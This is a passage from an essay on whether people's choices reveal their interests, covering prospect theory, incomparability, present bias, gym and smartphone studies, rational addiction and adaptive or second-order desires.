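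Rewording a question can change which option people choose. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and asked two groups to choose between two programmes against it. They told the first group that one programme would save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save the 200 for certain. They told the second group that 400 people would die under one programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain outcome, although it was the same as in the first group, since saving 200 of the 600 means that 400 die.

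The two groups consisted of different people, so nobody in the experiment gave contradictory answers. But the gap between the groups is far too large to be chance, so many people in each group would have answered differently had they been in the other. A defender of utility maximisation has very little basis for counting these as different options. Regret could distinguish one outcome of "nothing" from another, but the two descriptions of the disease differ only in their wording.

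### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to predict such choices. It starts from a reference point, usually what a person has now, and treats outcomes as gains or losses from there. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe a value function whose curve flattens out as gains or losses grow, and which falls more sharply below the reference point than it rises above it. They fitted it with the formulas

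v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x

Because of the exponent, the second hundred dollars won or lost matters less than the first. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion. A win of $150 scores about 82 and a loss of $100 about −129, so a person with this value function would refuse a coin toss for those stakes.

The theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights. For gains, their formula was

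w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

A gamble that pays x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has the value w(p)·v(x). The weighting formula gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. It also gives a lot of weight to the last step to certainty. Going from a 99% chance to a 100% chance raises the weight from about 0.91 to 1, while going from 33% to 34% raises it by only about 0.005. This explains the Allais choices, because an extra 1% chance of nothing matters a lot when it removes certainty but very little when it lowers the chance of winning from 34% to 33%. With these parameters, the 1992 version of the theory predicts both majority choices.

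The theory amends utility maximisation without replacing it, as long as a person's reference point stays fixed. She still picks the option with the highest score, and the scores rank all gambles completely and transitively, so her choices fit a utility function over gambles even though they can violate the independence axiom. But when the reference point moves, her preferences can change even if the final outcomes are the same. In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky told one group of people that they had received 1,000 pounds and could now take either a further 500 or an even chance of a further 1,000. They told another group that they had received 2,000 and must now either lose 500 or face an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups were choosing between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but 84% took the certain 1,500 in the version with gains and only 31% did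 in the version with losses.

No ranking of final amounts can produce both results. Prospect theory therefore amends the idea of maximisation for a fixed description of the options, but rejects the idea that one utility function over outcomes covers all of a person's choices. It also does not fully specify the reference point, so a theorist who chooses it after seeing the data can fit almost anything. Hodgson makes the same complaint about utility itself. The disease experiment avoids this problem because the wording fixes the reference point in advance. "Saved" implies a starting point at which everybody dies, and "die" implies one at which everybody lives.

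### Does inconsistency cost anything?

Philosophers and economists who defend the axioms as rules of reason often rely on a story about exploitation called the money pump. Take the gym member who prefers the gym to the pool, the pool to the sofa and the sofa to the gym. She has planned an evening at the pool. A trader offers to let her switch to the gym for a dollar, then to the sofa for another dollar, then back to the pool for a third. She accepts each offer because she prefers the new option to the one she has, and she ends up back at the pool with three dollars less.

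People who make the Allais choices can fall into a similar trap, though it takes two stages. A woman holds a 34% chance of 2,400. She pays a little to exchange it for a 33% chance of 2,500, which she prefers. The organisers then reveal whether the ticket drawn is one of the 66 in 100 that lose under both gambles. If it isn't, she has a 33-in-34 chance of 2,500, and she may well pay again to exchange this for 2,400 for certain. If she does, she has paid twice for what she would have had by doing nothing.

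Neither woman has to fall for it. A person who foresees the whole sequence can refuse the first trade, or make it and stick to her plan at the second stage. In practice, people seem to learn to avoid such losses. In an experiment published in 1990, the economists Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded repeatedly against subjects who showed preference reversals, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few losing rounds. This weakens the claim that inconsistent people lose out, since they stop before they lose much. But it also suggests that the subjects did not stand by their original answers once those answers cost them money. We still can't tell whether the choice or the valuation had been wrong.

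### Options that people cannot rank

A person can also lack a ranking of two options without contradicting herself. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. He preferred neither, but he was not indifferent between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the case to explain a test for incommensurability, the relation between two options when neither is better and they are not equal. The test makes one option slightly better, for instance by letting the student contribute a little more to the fight. If he had been indifferent, he would now prefer that option. If he still has no preference, the original options were not equal. His preferences then violate completeness, but he has made no error that more information or clearer thinking would necessarily remove.

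The philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written most about such hard choices, would instead call the student's options "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. In her view, he can compare them even though neither is better. Wang also mentions a minority of philosophers who think that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, and that people just don't know which. The small improvement test cannot refute this view, because a person who is very unsure which option is better will stay unsure after a tiny improvement to one of them.

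Incomplete preferences also seem to allow a money pump. Suppose the student has no preference between staying at home and fighting, whether he fights with a good rifle or a bad one. He might trade the place with the good rifle for staying at home, then trade that for the place with the bad rifle, which he definitely likes less than the place he gave up. But no preference forced him to make either trade. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that such a person can protect himself by never taking an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Having given up the good rifle, the student would refuse the bad one. He doesn't have to complete his ranking, but he does have to remember what he turned down. An observer who sees only his last choice, to stay at home, may wrongly conclude that he prefers it to fighting.

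Observers make a related mistake when they force people to choose. Companies that train chatbots commonly show a person two replies, ask which is better, and fit a numerical score to thousands of these choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that the person usually has no way to say that she cannot compare the two, for example because one is kinder and the other more candid. If she must pick, she may pick differently on different days, and they prove that a system learning from her will then model her reasoning as imperfect. The fault is in the question, which doesn't let her give her actual view. Chang, quoted by Wang, complains more broadly that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices".

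Repeated comparisons give some evidence of the difference. Suppose she picks the kind reply over the candid one half the time, and an improved version of the kind reply over the candid one also half the time, but picks the improved version over the original 95% of the time. If she had one score for each reply, and her errors depended only on the difference between scores, the even splits would mean that all three scores were equal, and she could not choose the improved version so reliably. Her choices therefore don't fit a model with noise and a single scale. They fit incomparability, but a simpler explanation is that she has a settled preference she can't work out. Kindness and candour are hard to weigh against each other, while the two kind replies are easy to compare because one is just a better version of the other. An "I can't decide" button would help, but it would not separate these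 two explanations either.

### How consistent people are

Experimenters looking for contradictions choose questions likely to produce them. To find out how people do on ordinary budgeting decisions, the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman tested more than a thousand Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). Each subject divided money between two accounts 25 times, at an exchange rate that changed from round to round. One of the two accounts, picked at random with equal odds, then paid out. A set of such choices fits some utility function as long as it contains no cycles, in the sense used in Samuelson's test.

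Since almost anyone will slip at least once in 25 rounds, the economists measured how serious the slips were. Suppose a woman buys bundle A when B would have cost only 90% of her budget, and on another day buys B when A would have cost 95% of it. These choices contradict each other. But if we assume that she can overlook savings of just over 5%, the second choice no longer shows that she prefers B, and the contradiction goes away. Her score is then 0.95, while a person who never contradicts herself scores 1. The Dutch subjects averaged 0.88, so on average the economists had to overlook savings of about 12% to remove every contradiction. They also found that, after allowing for income and education, a score one standard deviation higher went with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth on average.

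Most of these people came fairly close to maximising some utility function, but that function need not be sensible. Someone who puts all her money in the first account every time, even when the second pays twice as much, passes the test perfectly. Because every round used the same kind of question in the same format, there was also little opportunity for the effects of wording that Tversky and Kahneman had found to appear.

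A team led by the psychologist Kai Ruggeri repeated the 1979 questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries and reported in 2020 that 94% of the items replicated, though often with smaller effects. So people can be fairly consistent within one format and still show the Allais pattern. The two findings are compatible if being a utility maximiser is a matter of degree.

### Tastes or difficulty

Whether these patterns are tastes or errors matters to anyone who acts on another person's behalf. Suppose a woman holds a ticket with a 90% chance of paying $25 and says she would sell it for $18. If she dislikes the risk of missing out that much, an agent who sells the ticket for $19 has done her a favour. If she named a low price because the ticket was hard to value, he has cost her $3.50 on average for no benefit. An agent who knows only her price can't tell whether to act on it.

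In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, the economist Ryan Oprea (2024) removed the risk from gambles but kept the difficulty of valuing them. He described each gamble as a hundred boxes, for example 90 with $25 in them and 10 with nothing. In the lottery version, the experimenter opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the "mirror" version, he opened all the boxes and paid the average. The mirror of this example pays exactly $22.50, so valuing it at less is a mistake, whatever a person's attitude to risk.

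Subjects made the mistakes that prospect theory describes. They undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued mirrors with few, and did the opposite when the boxes contained losses. Overall, this pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong, although subjects who chose in a loss-averse way could not lose anything. People who showed the pattern strongly in one version tended to show it strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is how people would behave if the pattern came from tastes for risk. Difficult arithmetic apparently didn't cause the mistakes, since using four boxes instead of a hundred made little difference. Oprea thinks that people avoid the effort of setting the problem up properly and use rough rules instead. He concludes that economists should leave these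 patterns out when they judge what is good for people, but he does not claim that people have no real attitudes to risk.

The psychologists and economists Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed his data and reached a different conclusion. Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada that three quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of the mirrors matched their actual value, while the median valuation of the lotteries followed prospect theory. Many subjects may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. About 21% valued some option above a strictly better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

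Simonsohn also shows how carelessness can look like prospect theory. A subject who names prices at random between $0 and $25 will average $12.50. That looks like risk-seeking for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average, and like risk aversion for a 90% chance, which is worth $22.50. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025), which gives a revised summary of the critique, argues that carelessness also produces the correlation between people's answers on lotteries and on mirrors, since a person who is careless with one is likely to be careless with the other.

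Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objects that the comprehension questions were meant to train subjects, whose error rate fell sharply as they answered them. He also shows that the result still holds on average among subjects who made no errors on these questions. About three quarters of the wrong valuations in this group lean towards prospect theory, and the correlation remains. Both sides can be right about these numbers, because the typical subject who understood the mirrors priced them correctly while a minority got them badly wrong in one direction. This minority is enough to show that the pattern can arise without risk. It is weaker evidence that rough rules produced the pattern, because near the end of a price scale most of the room for any error, careless or not, is on one side.

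Noise of this kind cannot explain the Allais results. When people choose between two options, random answers pull the shares towards one half, but Kahneman and Tversky found 82% and 83%. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, therefore used simple choices to look for mistakes. A subject might choose between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30, or between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30, which divides both chances by five. Expected utility requires the subject to choose the same prize in both cases. In the main experiment, 999 subjects chose the safe option 74% of the time when it was certain, and 15 percentage points less often when the chances were divided.

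Before each choice, many subjects also filled in a table of the possible payments and their probabilities, and they got 11% of the tables for the gambles wrong. The gap was 15 points with correct tables and 8 with incorrect ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the pattern came from misunderstanding. In riskless versions of the tasks, however, the pattern became much weaker when Bernheim and colleagues looked only at subjects who understood that there was no risk.

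These results make it more likely that the preference for certainty is a real taste, at least for people who understand their options. They don't settle the matter, because the tables also missed a substantial share of the mistakes in the riskless tasks, where the right answer was known. A person can write down every prize and probability correctly and still combine them badly, which is the kind of difficulty Oprea has in mind. The prices that people put on gambles deserve less trust than their simple choices. When Oprea changed how subjects stated their valuations, the answers moved about four times as much as when he removed the risk.

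## Whether people know their interest and act on it

A person can rank her options consistently and still do badly by her own standards. She may be wrong about what is good for her, or she may be right about it and do something else. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of a car buyer who overestimates how much pleasure a new car will bring and how long it will last. He may be better off spending the money some other way, but he can't see that when he buys the car. A smoker who wants to quit and believes every warning on the packet, but still lights a cigarette on the way home, knows what is good for him and fails to act on it.

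In many cases, people who act against their interest may either not know what it is or know and fail to act on it. A man of forty who has saved nothing for retirement may have no idea how much he will need, or he may know exactly and put off the paperwork every month. His bank statements look the same either way. A pension calculator might help him if he doesn't know, but if he does, he probably needs an employer who deducts the money before he sees it.

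### Predicting one's own feelings

Psychologists call a prediction of one's future feelings an affective forecast. People marry, change jobs and buy cars partly because of how they expect to feel afterwards, so if their forecasts are poor, they often don't know what will make them happy. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared forecasts with experience by asking students about romantic relationships, university teachers about tenure (a permanent post), and voters about an election for governor of Texas. Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 to 7.

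| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Two months after a break-up | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| Six months into a new relationship | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| First five years after being refused tenure | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| First five years after getting tenure | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| A month after one's candidate lost | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| A month after one's candidate won | 4.9 | 4.4 |

People expected all three bad events to hurt far more than they seem to have, while their forecasts for good events were roughly right, except for tenure. Gilbert and colleagues attribute much of this to defences that soften bad news, such as deciding that an ex-partner was never suitable. These defences work best when people don't notice them, so people leave them out of their forecasts. The losing voters had predicted that they would go on disliking the winner, George W. Bush, but a month later their opinion of him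 had improved, before he had taken office.

The tenure result is fragile because only seven of the people who replied had been refused tenure in the previous five years. In the studies of students and teachers, one group made the forecasts and another had lived through the events. Students who dread a break-up may cling to their partners, in which case those whose relationships had ended would mostly be tougher people. The election study avoids this problem because the same voters predicted and later reported their feelings, but the researchers reached only 25 of them after the election.

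Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the questions researchers asked had exaggerated the error in people's forecasts of their feelings. Someone who has just imagined an election defeat and is asked how happy she will be "in general" may think the question is about how she will feel when she remembers the defeat. Weeks later, a researcher asks how happy she is in general without mentioning the election. Before the 2008 American presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students to imagine that Barack Obama had won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted a happiness of about 3 out of 9, whether they were asked about their happiness in general or about the result. After the election, those who rated their general happiness were much happier than they had predicted, while those who rated their happiness about Obama's victory were as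 unhappy as they had expected. Among supporters of both candidates, forecasts correlated at 0.89 with later feelings about the result, but at only 0.30 with general happiness.

In a further study, 75% of those who had answered the general question said they had taken it to mean how happy they would be when the election came to mind. Forecasts were also milder when two extra questions made the meaning clear. Students who answered these questions expected a happiness of 5.1 after a disappointing exam grade, compared with 4.3 among students who did not.

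Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated an objection like this, arguing that someone who forgets how seldom she will think about the defeat has made a real mistake about her future. They also ran laboratory experiments in which people rated their feelings only minutes after bad news. In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert accused Levine and colleagues of overlooking contrary studies and miscoding others. The objection from Levine and colleagues probably does account for part of the gap. But someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know how she will feel on ordinary days, when she isn't thinking about the decision. If she confuses that with how she will feel when she remembers leaving, she can choose badly even if she predicts the latter accurately.

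### Defending choices one did not make

People can also be wrong about choices they have already made. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only about 13% of these swaps at the time. When they didn't notice, they usually explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none.

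Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. They later found it among supermarket shoppers tasting jam, which suggests it is not just a quirk of choosing between faces that nobody cares much about. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers missed at least half of the swaps.

People in these experiments could explain choices they had never made, so a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what led to a choice. This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since a man may reliably prefer one face without remembering it well enough to spot the substitution. In a later experiment with faces, people who saw the same pairs again tended to pick the face they had been tricked into defending. So asking people about their preferences can change those preferences, and an adviser who asks a client why she wants something may hear a reason she has only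 just made up.

### Knowing better and doing worse

Socrates denied that anyone knowingly chooses the worse of two options. In Plato's *Protagoras*, he considers the common view that a man can know what is best and be overcome by pleasure. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that pleasure is the only good. Being overcome by pleasure would then mean being overcome by good, so the man would be taking less good because good had overcome him. Socrates finds this absurd and concludes that the man has measured wrongly. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, just as near objects do, and the man lacks skill in measuring them. If Socrates is right, the smoker is in the same position as the car buyer, and better information would correct both their choices.

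The argument assumes that people always want most what they judge to be best. If they can want something else more, a smoker may weigh the consequences of smoking perfectly and still smoke.

Aristotle thought that Socrates' view plainly contradicts what we see people do. He argues in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that someone can have knowledge without using it. A drunk man can recite a philosopher's verses without taking in what they mean. Similarly, a man with a strong appetite may know that sweet things are bad for him and fail to apply this to the cake in front of him, even while he says aloud that he shouldn't eat it. Aristotle admits that this makes Socrates partly right, because on this account appetite never leads someone to act against knowledge he is fully using.

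In 1970, the philosopher Donald Davidson defined weakness of will without reference to appetite. A person shows it when he does something intentionally, believes he could do something else instead, and judges that the alternative would be better, all things considered. Davidson's example is a man who remembers in bed that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better, on balance, to stay there and sleep, which is also the more pleasant option, but he gets up and brushes them out of duty or habit.

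Davidson also accepted that people do what they most want and that they most want what they judge to be better, and these two principles seem to make such cases impossible. He responded by distinguishing two judgements. The man thinks that, given all his reasons, staying in bed is better. This judgement is about what his reasons support, so it doesn't contradict his outright judgement, expressed in his action, that getting up is better. He is irrational because he doesn't draw the conclusion his own reasons support. Critics reply that some smokers judge outright that the cigarette is the worse choice and smoke it anyway, which Davidson's solution rules out.

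By this definition, the smoker's behaviour can't show whether his will is weak. He may have persuaded himself on the way home that one cigarette would do no harm, in which case he changed his mind rather than showing a weak will. Economists avoid this problem by comparing what a person plans with what she does when the time comes.

### Present bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person values a course of action at

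U = u₀ + b(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

where u₀ is how well things go for her today, u₁ tomorrow, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight of each further day by the same proportion. The factor b reduces the weight of every later day relative to today, and b = 1 means no present bias.

Suppose that a visit to the gym on Monday costs a woman 6 units of effort and brings her 10 units of health on Tuesday, while staying at home scores 0. Set δ at 1, so that she isn't impatient in the ordinary sense, and b at 0.5. The visit is then worth

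on Sunday: 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2

on Monday: −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1

On Sunday she prefers to go, and on Monday she prefers to stay at home, although she has learned nothing new about the visit. Impatience alone can't produce this reversal. With b at 1 and δ at 0.5, the visit is worth −0.5 on Sunday and −1 on Monday, so she prefers to stay at home on both days.

Economists distinguish people who foresee such reversals from people who don't. A naive woman expects on Sunday that she will go, and expects it again the following Sunday. A sophisticated one knows that she will stay at home unless she does something to prevent it. She might promise to pay a friend a sum worth 2 units if she misses the session. Staying at home on Monday would then score −2 and going −1, so she goes and never has to pay. Her promise is a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises an option she expects to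 tempt her. Most people are probably somewhere in between, aware of their present bias but inclined to underestimate it.

### Paying for unused gym visits

Many real gym members, like the one who stays on the sofa, go too rarely for their membership to save them money. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, uses the records of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who chose a monthly contract at the full price of $70 or more went 4.4 times a month on average during their first six months, so each visit cost them $17.27. They could have paid $12 for a single visit, or $10 with a ten-visit pass. Four in five would have saved money with the pass. Among the earliest to join, those on monthly contracts could have saved an average of $614 of the roughly $1,400 they spent over their whole membership.

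The pass offered the same freedom to go whenever they liked, so wanting that freedom does not explain why these members chose the contract. They were also slow to cancel. A short letter was enough, but on average more than two full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187.

A sophisticated person with present bias might choose the monthly contract deliberately, because once she has paid the fee, a visit costs her nothing extra, so she is more likely to go. But she would also know that she tends to put off cancelling, and DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that with b at 0.8 she would cancel within about five days of giving up the gym. A naive member thinks every day that she will write the letter tomorrow. For naive members with b at 0.7, the model reproduces the delay of over 60 days found in the records, at least if the nuisance of cancelling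 doesn't vary much from day to day.

Members might instead overrate how efficient they will be at getting things done, which would produce the same pattern without any struggle for self-control. Sales staff may also have pushed the monthly contract. Sales pressure can't fully explain the pattern, though, because members of one health insurance plan, whose insurer had told them they could pay $6 a visit, still paid over $10 a visit under the monthly contract. The economists also asked 48 people in a Californian shopping mall how often they would go to their own health clubs in the coming month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, more than double the 4.2 in the club records. These were different people from the members in the study, so the comparison is only suggestive.

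If overconfidence is the right explanation, the gym member fails in both ways. She doesn't do what she planned, and she doesn't foresee this when she signs the contract. Her mistake is about her own future behaviour, so a leaflet on the benefits of exercise would not correct it.

### Phones and self-set limits

Gym records show what people did but not whether they wanted to be stopped from doing it. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested this experimentally for smartphone use. They recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

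Some participants, picked at random, could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and for 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Lower use in one period therefore led to lower use later, as it would if phone use is a habit.

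The economists also let a random group set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted them and kept these up until the last weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. They knew that without limits they would use their phones more than they wanted to. People were also slightly naive, since those in the control group underestimated their future use by about 4%.

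Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spent on the apps, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because in the model each day's excess use also strengthens the habit behind later use. The 48-minute estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and the surveys walked them through setting limits that matched the screen time they called ideal. The economists expect that an optional setting alone would have had a smaller effect.

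People who were paid to use their phones less reported better concentration and less distraction, but the experiment found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The limits brought people's phone use closer to their own plans, but this doesn't show that the plans were good for them.

### Rational addiction

The boldest defence of rationality in this area is *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. They argued that even an addict may be carrying out the best plan available to him. In their model, what a person gets from consuming an amount c depends on a stock S of past consumption, which grows with use and fades with time:

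Sₜ₊₁ = (1 − d)Sₜ + cₜ

Here d is the share of the stock that fades in each period. For a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the person worse off overall but makes another dose more attractive. For instance, a heavy smoker is less healthy than a non-smoker but gets more out of the next cigarette. Becker and Murphy's addict knows about both effects. He adds up the effects of each cigarette on the rest of his life, with ordinary impatience and no present bias, and smokes if the total is positive. He may well be unhappy, but on this view he would be even unhappier without cigarettes.

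The theory makes a prediction that could fail, so it does more than redescribe whatever addicts do. A rational addict who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year should cut down now, because smoking today would leave him with a craving that will be expensive to satisfy. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman reported that American cigarette sales fell ahead of price rises. Such data are hard to interpret, because other things that affect smoking change at the same time.

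The phone experiment provided a cleaner test. Participants learned three weeks in advance whether they would be paid to reduce their use. For those who would be, an hour on the phone was about to become more expensive, so a rational addict would have started weakening the habit at once. Before the payments began, they cut their use by only 12% of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who take full account of their habits, and they may not have cut it at all. Yet the same people forecast quite accurately how long the effects of the payments would last, which suggests that they knew their phone use was a habit but behaved as if they weren't paying attention to it.

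Rational addiction can easily explain why the payments had lasting effects, since the theory assumes that people form habits. Unused gym memberships are harder to explain. Exercise is also habit-forming, and a rational person might buy a membership as a gamble on acquiring the habit, knowing that she will probably fail. But she would have no reason to start with the contract that costs more for the few visits she is likely to make, or to keep paying for months after she has given up.

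Becker and Murphy's theory can't explain why people want commitment devices. Their addict will carry out today's plan unless something unexpected happens, so a limit he can't override is at best useless to him, and at worst stops him from using his phone when he has a good reason to. He would not give up $4.20 for it. Other economists have warned that people may accept commitment devices to please the experimenter or because they are confused, but that is less plausible for limits that people kept for twelve weeks. About a quarter of the participants also said that payments for reducing their phone use were worth more to them than the cash itself, because they wanted the incentive.

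In 2001 Gul and Pesendorfer, the defenders of economics without psychology, proposed another way to reconcile paying for a limit with maximising a utility function. In their model, resisting an available temptation lowers a person's utility, so she can be better off without the option even if she would never have taken it. But the utility function then has to rank sets of options, not just what the person ends up with. The model also contradicts the claim Becker and Murphy wanted to defend, that an addict is no worse off for having his drug within reach.

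### Where people fail and where they don't

Present bias can reverse a ranking only when the costs and benefits of a choice arrive at different times. It doesn't affect a choice between two soups for lunch, because the price and the taste arrive together. People's answers in the survey for the phone study fit this pattern. The five activities they most often said they did too much or too little of were exercising, saving for retirement, eating unhealthy food, browsing social media and using a smartphone.

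Even in these areas, people do not get everything wrong. The gym members who signed up for a year went more often in the early months than those who paid by the month, so people had some idea of how keen they were. Members who started on an annual contract lost nothing on average compared with paying by the visit, largely because the contract ended unless they renewed it, so those who rarely went could leave without doing anything. Much of the money that monthly members wasted therefore depended on the design of the contract.

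The damage can also be modest. In a policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the loss from self-control problems on these apps at $4.62 per person over three weeks. They point out that people can use something more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it. About 42% of their participants did not want to change how long they spent on their phones.

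Self-control problems also increased some people's phone use much more than others'. They added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. An observer who subtracted the average 48 minutes from everyone's total to estimate how much they really wanted to use their phones would subtract far too much for the first group and less than half the right amount for the second.

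## Longings that choices do not show

A longing is a desire that a person's choices do not show, because the thing she wants is unavailable, or because she doesn't recognise the desire, has given it up or hasn't yet formed it. For example, an observer who corrected a woman's phone use perfectly for failures of self-control would learn how much she wants to use her phone while everyone around her uses theirs. She might prefer that nobody used one, but no setting on her phone can bring that about. Longings are harder to find than failures of self-control because they may leave no record. When a gym member stays at home, by contrast, the fees she paid for nothing are evidence of the failure.

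### Options nobody offered

A man wants to live in a village where the neighbours know one another and keep an eye on each other's children. He can afford a flat in the city or a house in a commuter suburb, and he takes the flat. A utility function that fits his choice must give the flat a higher number than the house, say 2 and 1. It can give the village any number, such as 100 or −100, because revealed preference ranks only the options he could have taken. Watching him choose between other flats and suburban houses won't show how much he values the village.

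Economists can sometimes value an option that doesn't exist by adding up the value of its parts. If people pay extra for a garden and extra for a nearby station, an economist can estimate what they would pay for a flat with both. But the parts must already be for sale. The man wants the village because of how his neighbours would behave there, and he can't buy that with any house.

### Desires given up

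In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which change to fit what a person can get. The fox doesn't change his preference on purpose, as a Stoic does when he trains himself to want less, or because he has tasted the grapes and disliked them. Elster suggested that adaptation, unlike learning, should reverse when circumstances do. If the branch drops, the fox should want the grapes again, but someone who has tasted them and disliked them still won't.

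Amartya Sen thought that people in lasting hardship cut their desires down to what seems possible. This worried him because governments and economists often judge how well people are doing by how satisfied they are. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, which asked about health rather than desires. Almost half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no clean water and apparently no sense that anything was wrong. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand water and electricity.

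The philosopher H. E. Baber objected in 2007 that many people in such examples haven't adapted their preferences. A woman who carries bricks for low pay because she would otherwise earn nothing has taken the best option she had. She would accept better pay tomorrow, so the problem is her options rather than her desires. The women in Andhra Pradesh fit either account. The programme may have revived a desire they had given up or created a new one, or they may have wanted clean water all along and only then thought that asking would work. Their earlier choices would have looked the same in each case.

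### Wanting to want something else

Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. Frankfurt called these first-order and second-order desires, respectively. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to the office every day, but she wishes she had the courage to quit and paint.

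An observer who follows the lawyer for ten years will rank law above painting, which correctly describes her conduct. Her wish can't appear in that ranking because it is a wish to have a different one. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want to take the drug. The lawyer, by contrast, wants her desire to paint to be strong enough that she acts on it.

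Smaller actions are just as ambiguous. Brown lists six explanations for someone watching an online video for twelve seconds. For example, the viewer may like such videos, hate them or think them a waste of time, or he may have stopped scrolling because his wife was talking to him.

The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. The lawyer's idea of painting could come from a film about Van Gogh, much as her career came from her parents. Brown concedes that she may only have begun to want to paint when a colleague asked whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Frankfurt answered that some desires are a person's own because she identifies with them wholeheartedly, but a woman who has practised law for ten years while dreaming of painting is hardly wholehearted about either. Her second-order desire shows that she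 is divided, and we would need a further argument to say which side is right.

### Selves not yet formed

The lawyer knows what she would be doing if she painted, but the people in Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. Callard's main example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, though for now it bores her. She may need the prospect of a good grade to keep going, but in Callard's view the grade isn't her whole reason, because she would be disappointed to get an A and still be bored. She is acting on a value she only partly understands. But an observer who sees her doze through a symphony and put on pop songs afterwards will conclude that she prefers pop, which is true of her now.

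L. A. Paul describes a deeper problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Suppose a woman scores life without a child at 6 and life with one at 4, and that her scores will change to 3 and 9 if she has a child but otherwise stay the same. Either way, she will end up preferring the life she has to the one she turned down. Revealed preference records her choice but doesn't determine which set of scores she should have used to make it.

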